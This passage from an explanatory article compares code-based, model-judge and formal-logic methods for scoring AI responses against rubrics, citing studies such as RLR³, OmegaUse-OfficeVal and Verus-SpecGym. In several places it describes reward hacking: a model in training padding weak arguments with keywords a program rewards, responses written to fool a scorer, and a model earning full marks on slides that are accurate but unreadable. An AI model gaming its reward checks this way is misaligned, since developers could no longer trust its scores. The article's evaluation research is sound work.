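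Code has a clearer advantage in speed. The fastest programs took about 0.009 seconds per comparison, 192 times faster than the Qwen judge. Programs are also easier to inspect. In Claude's program for medical accuracy, the stated maximum is 20 points, but the parts add up to only 19, so even a perfect answer would score 95%. A reader can find and fix this mistake, whereas a similar error in a judge might go unnoticed.

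The drawback is that a model in training can learn to exploit fixed rules. GPT-5.5's program for rating arguments lists "because", "evidence" and "study" as signs that an argument gives reasons. If training rewarded those words, a model could scatter them through a bad argument. Dhole and colleagues acknowledge this risk but did not train a model using their programs' scores as rewards.

### Dividing a rubric between code and a judge

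Many rubrics contain some criteria that suit code and others that need judgment. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) handle them separately in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*. Their method, RLR³, trains models to answer questions about images. If a criterion has a definite answer, such as a time, a number or a position in the image, a language model extracts the value from the response and a program compares it with the correct one. A language model judges the remaining criteria and gives no, half or full credit. About 61% of the criteria in the data used to train the scoring model went to the program.

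Yu and colleagues don't show the extracting model the image or the correct value, because it might copy the answer from them when the response never states it. They also require the program to check a value from the response, not the extracting model's opinion. Otherwise, the model could decide whether a response correctly describes a man's hat and position and output "true", and the program's exact check would only confirm the model's judgment was "true".

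To test whether the program made the reward harder to exploit, the team scored 1,000 ordinary responses and 1,000 deliberately faulty ones. The first column of figures shows accuracy on ordinary responses, and the others show how often faulty responses received undeserved credit.

| Scoring method | Ordinary responses | No final answer | Wrong but plausible | Written to fool the scorer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
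| Program, with answers and images hidden from the model | 95.0% | 11.5% | 5.6% | 18.0% |
| Program, with nothing hidden | 94.6% | 15.7% | 7.5% | 22.4% |
| No program | 95.3% | 15.1% | 7.1% | 21.2% |

An audit of ordinary responses would have found no benefit from the program. On faulty responses, the program reduced undeserved credit by 1.5 to 3.6 percentage points, but only when the model couldn't see the answers. When nothing was hidden from the model, using the program was slightly worse than not using it.

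Even when the answers were hidden, attackers could fool the model that extracted values for the program. Among responses written to fool the scorer, undeserved credit was more common on criteria that a program checked (21.4%) than on those that a model judged (13.7%). The two groups contain different criteria, so this doesn't show that programs are easier to fool, but a program can't check a criterion reliably if the value it receives is wrong.

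Models trained with RLR³ averaged 0.8 to 1.7 points higher on 15 benchmarks than models rewarded only for the final answer. Some of that gain may come from other parts of the method, such as withholding all reward from a response that fails an essential criterion.

### The kinds of check that real criteria need

Dücker, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments*, studied rubrics for the spreadsheets, slides and documents that junior investment bankers produce. Two practising bankers independently judged 2,464 criteria across 24 tasks and agreed on 92.1%, and a senior reviewer settled the rest. The team sorted the criteria by the kind of check they require and measured how often several automated judges were wrong. The table gives the error rates of the team's own judge, Gandalf, running on Gemini 3 Flash.

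| What the judge must do | Share of criteria | Gandalf's error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Recompute a figure from its inputs | 21.2% | 7.0% |
| Assess fonts, colours, layout and branding | 16.5% | 16.1% |
| Compare a stated figure with its source | 16.2% | 4.8% |
| Confirm that required files, sections or columns exist | 13.1% | 4.9% |
| Trace a value between sheets or files | 9.2% | 15.4% |
| Check titles, labels and headings | 9.1% | 9.0% |
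| Check disclosures and the reasoning behind claims | 5.2% | 10.3% |
| Check dates and the order of periods | 5.0% | 7.0% |
| Check accounting rules | 4.6% | 10.9% |

About 60% of the criteria involve recomputing figures, comparing them with sources, confirming that parts exist or checking labels, all of which seem suited to code. But Dücker and colleagues found that a criterion's wording doesn't show how to check it. Two criteria that both ask for a recalculated figure may require different files and different steps, so a program written before seeing the work may check the wrong place.

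A program can also miss information if it reads only the visible text. In the earlier sales workbook example, it would have to read the spreadsheet's formulas to tell typed constants from live formulas.

Gandalf is an AI agent that opens the files, decides which checks to run and writes code where useful. It is more flexible than a fixed program but less reproducible, because a language model chooses the checks each time. Gandalf was wrong on 9.2% of the criteria overall. The study used one piece of work per task, so the error rate could differ on work by other models.

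### Comparing the code with expert scores

Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *OmegaUse-OfficeVal*, rely on fixed programs instead. Their benchmark has 100 office tasks, such as reformatting a paper or calculating a payroll. Its rubrics contain 219 items that test whether the finished file is usable and 2,009 that test whether it meets the request. The team translated them into code in several steps:

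1. A language model drafts a rubric, and experts correct it and remove items that are vague or impossible to check.
2. A coding agent translates the rubric into a program, then looks for mismatches between the two.
3. Experts inspect the code item by item.
4. Experts mark files that AI agents have produced, and the team compares their verdicts with the program's.

When the program and the experts disagree, the solution depends on the cause. The team fixes bugs in the code, rewrites ambiguous items, and extends the program if it rejects a valid way of doing the task. If experts interpret an item differently, they agree on a common standard. The process repeats until the program and the experts agree closely enough, although Zhou and colleagues don't report the final rate of agreement.

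The benchmark's human results suggest that some mismatches may remain. The team paid people to do each task, and a senior expert had to accept their work, after revisions if necessary. The program then scored these submissions. Even counting only the highest score for each task, the average was 27.8 out of 100, and 29% of tasks scored zero.

Zhou and colleagues attribute the low scores to the difficulty of the tasks and to penalties for unintended changes. They also note that the experts who accepted the work couldn't check every detail. But the programs may be too strict, especially on files made by people, since the team had compared them with experts' judgments only on files made by AI agents. A file that fails a single usability check scores zero for the whole task, so one faulty check could give good work a zero. Having experts mark the human submissions against the same rubric items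 would help show which explanation is right.

### Logical specifications

A program gives a verdict on one response at a time. A logical specification can support the stronger claim that something holds in every case the rules allow. Researchers often use Z3, a program that looks for a way to satisfy a set of logical statements. It returns an example if it finds one, or reports that none exists. As *Sequent-Prover* (2026) notes, it can also return "unknown" if its method is incomplete or it runs out of time.

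Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *LLMEval-Logic*, use Z3 in a benchmark of Chinese reasoning problems. One problem asks which instruments a composer can add to a passage under six rules:

1. The horn requires the tuba.
2. The alto horn plays if and only if the trumpet plays and the horn doesn't.
3. The tuba and the alto horn never play together.
4. Either the trumpet or the tuba plays, but not both.
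5. The trumpet and the alto horn never play together.
6. At least one of the trumpet and the horn plays.

Z3 proves that the tuba must play by looking for a solution without it and finding none. If the tuba doesn't play, rule 4 requires the trumpet, rule 1 excludes the horn, and rule 2 requires the alto horn, which rule 5 forbids. The only combination that satisfies all six rules is the horn and the tuba.

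The benchmark tests whether a model can translate such problems into logic. The right answer isn't enough, because a faulty translation can produce it too. If a model writes "if" instead of "if and only if" in rule 2, Z3 still finds only the horn and the tuba, because rule 3 keeps out the alto horn anyway. But if the composer later dropped rule 3, only the faulty version would allow the alto horn to join them.

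Zhang and colleagues therefore add a rubric of 1,400 items for 246 problems. The items cover each logical relation, each stated fact and the question itself. Each item is both a written criterion and a statement that Z3 can check, but in the reported results a language model judged the items.

The rubric has the opposite weakness, because it checks for what should be present and can miss additions that don't belong. Suppose a model translates all six rules correctly but invents a seventh, that the tuba requires the trumpet. Every rubric item about the rules would pass, but Z3 would find no solution.

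When models chose their own logical symbols, Gemini 3.1 Pro's translations gave the right answer in Z3 for 65.9% of problems, passed the rubric for 57.7% and did both for 45.1%, the best combined result. When the team supplied the symbols, the best combined result was 60.2%, from GPT-5.4 Pro. For another 12% of problems, GPT-5.4 Pro's translations gave the right answer but failed the rubric, so a developer who checked only answers would have accepted them.

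Formal checking can still improve on a language model's judgment. In *LogicGraph* (2026), an evaluator that combined a language model with an automated theorem prover agreed with experts about whether proofs were valid more often than language-model judges did, even though the judges had reference solutions.

### Does the specification match the intent?

Programmers who prove software correct also have to translate an informal request into a formal one. *Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well AI agents do this on 581 problems from the programming competition site Codeforces. The agents wrote specifications for Verus, a tool that uses Z3 to prove that programs meet their specifications. Each specification defines which inputs are valid and which outputs are correct for each input.

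Let R_I be the set of input–output pairs that the informal request allows, and R_F the set that the formal specification allows. The specification is sound if it allows nothing wrong and complete if it allows everything right:

$$\text{sound: } R_F\subseteq R_I,\qquad \text{complete: } R_I\subseteq R_F$$

Agarwal and colleagues illustrate the possible failures with the simple task of finding the first position of a number in a sorted list. Positions start at 0, and the program should return −1 if the number is absent.

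| Fault in the specification | Case that exposes it |
|---|---|
| Requires each number to be larger than the last | Rejects the valid list 10, 20, 20, 20, 30 |
| Doesn't require the list to be sorted | Accepts the invalid list 3, 2, 3 |
| Doesn't allow −1 as an output | Rejects the correct output when 24 is absent |
| Accepts any position of the number | Accepts position 3 for the number 20, which first appears at position 1 |

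The last fault is especially dangerous, because Verus could prove that a program meets the specification even though it returns the wrong position.

The best agent, based on Gemini 3.1 Pro, wrote specifications that passed every test for 77.8% of the problems. Agents based on other leading models did so for 51.1% to 57.8%, and those based on open models for 21.5% to 25.5%. Agents often failed to specify problems that they could solve in ordinary code.

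These success rates come from test cases because, as Leveson pointed out, a proof can only relate one formal statement to another, and the request is in ordinary language. An expert could write a second specification and prove the two equivalent, but someone would then have to check the expert's version against the request.

Agarwal and colleagues instead made the specifications executable and ran them on the site's official tests. They also ran them on "hacks", inputs that competitors had designed to break one another's programs, which exposed faults that the official tests had missed. The measured success rate fell steadily as the team added tests, so some of the 77.8% may be wrong in ways that no test covered. A language model asked to judge the specifications was less reliable and missed 26% of the failures that the tests caught.

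Rubric writers would usually find this harder. Codeforces problems have precise rules and large collections of tests, while a request for tactful feedback or sound medical advice has neither. Rubric writers can still use the same method by collecting responses that should meet a criterion and others that shouldn't, then running the code on both. The sales reports with a subtotal and with decimals are tests of this kind. They can show that the code misapplies a criterion, but deciding whether the criterion belongs in the rubric requires evidence from experts, users or outcomes.

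### Keeping only what is easy to code

Making everything checkable can change what a rubric measures. Zhou and colleagues removed subjective requirements from tasks when they couldn't evaluate them reliably, and rewrote subjective rubric items as properties that a program could check. This makes scores more reproducible, but it might turn "the document looks professional" into "all headings use the same font", which a document can satisfy and still look terrible.

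A criterion rewritten as code can also be easier to exploit. The haemophilia rubric has a criterion about calling for help early. A simple program might check it by searching the opening sentences for "call" and "rapid response team", which would give full credit to "There is no need to call the rapid response team". A language-model judge would probably notice the negation.

In the banking rubrics, 21.7% of criteria concern visual style, disclosures or the reasoning behind claims. If developers kept only the criteria that were easy to code, they would drop many of these, and a model could earn full marks for accurate figures on unreadable slides. The model would be hacking the rubric rather than the judge, so even perfect code would not prevent it. RLR³ avoids this by leaving such criteria to a model judge, even though that judge makes mistakes. Developers who drop them can at least publish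 a list of what they dropped, so that users know what a high score doesn't cover.
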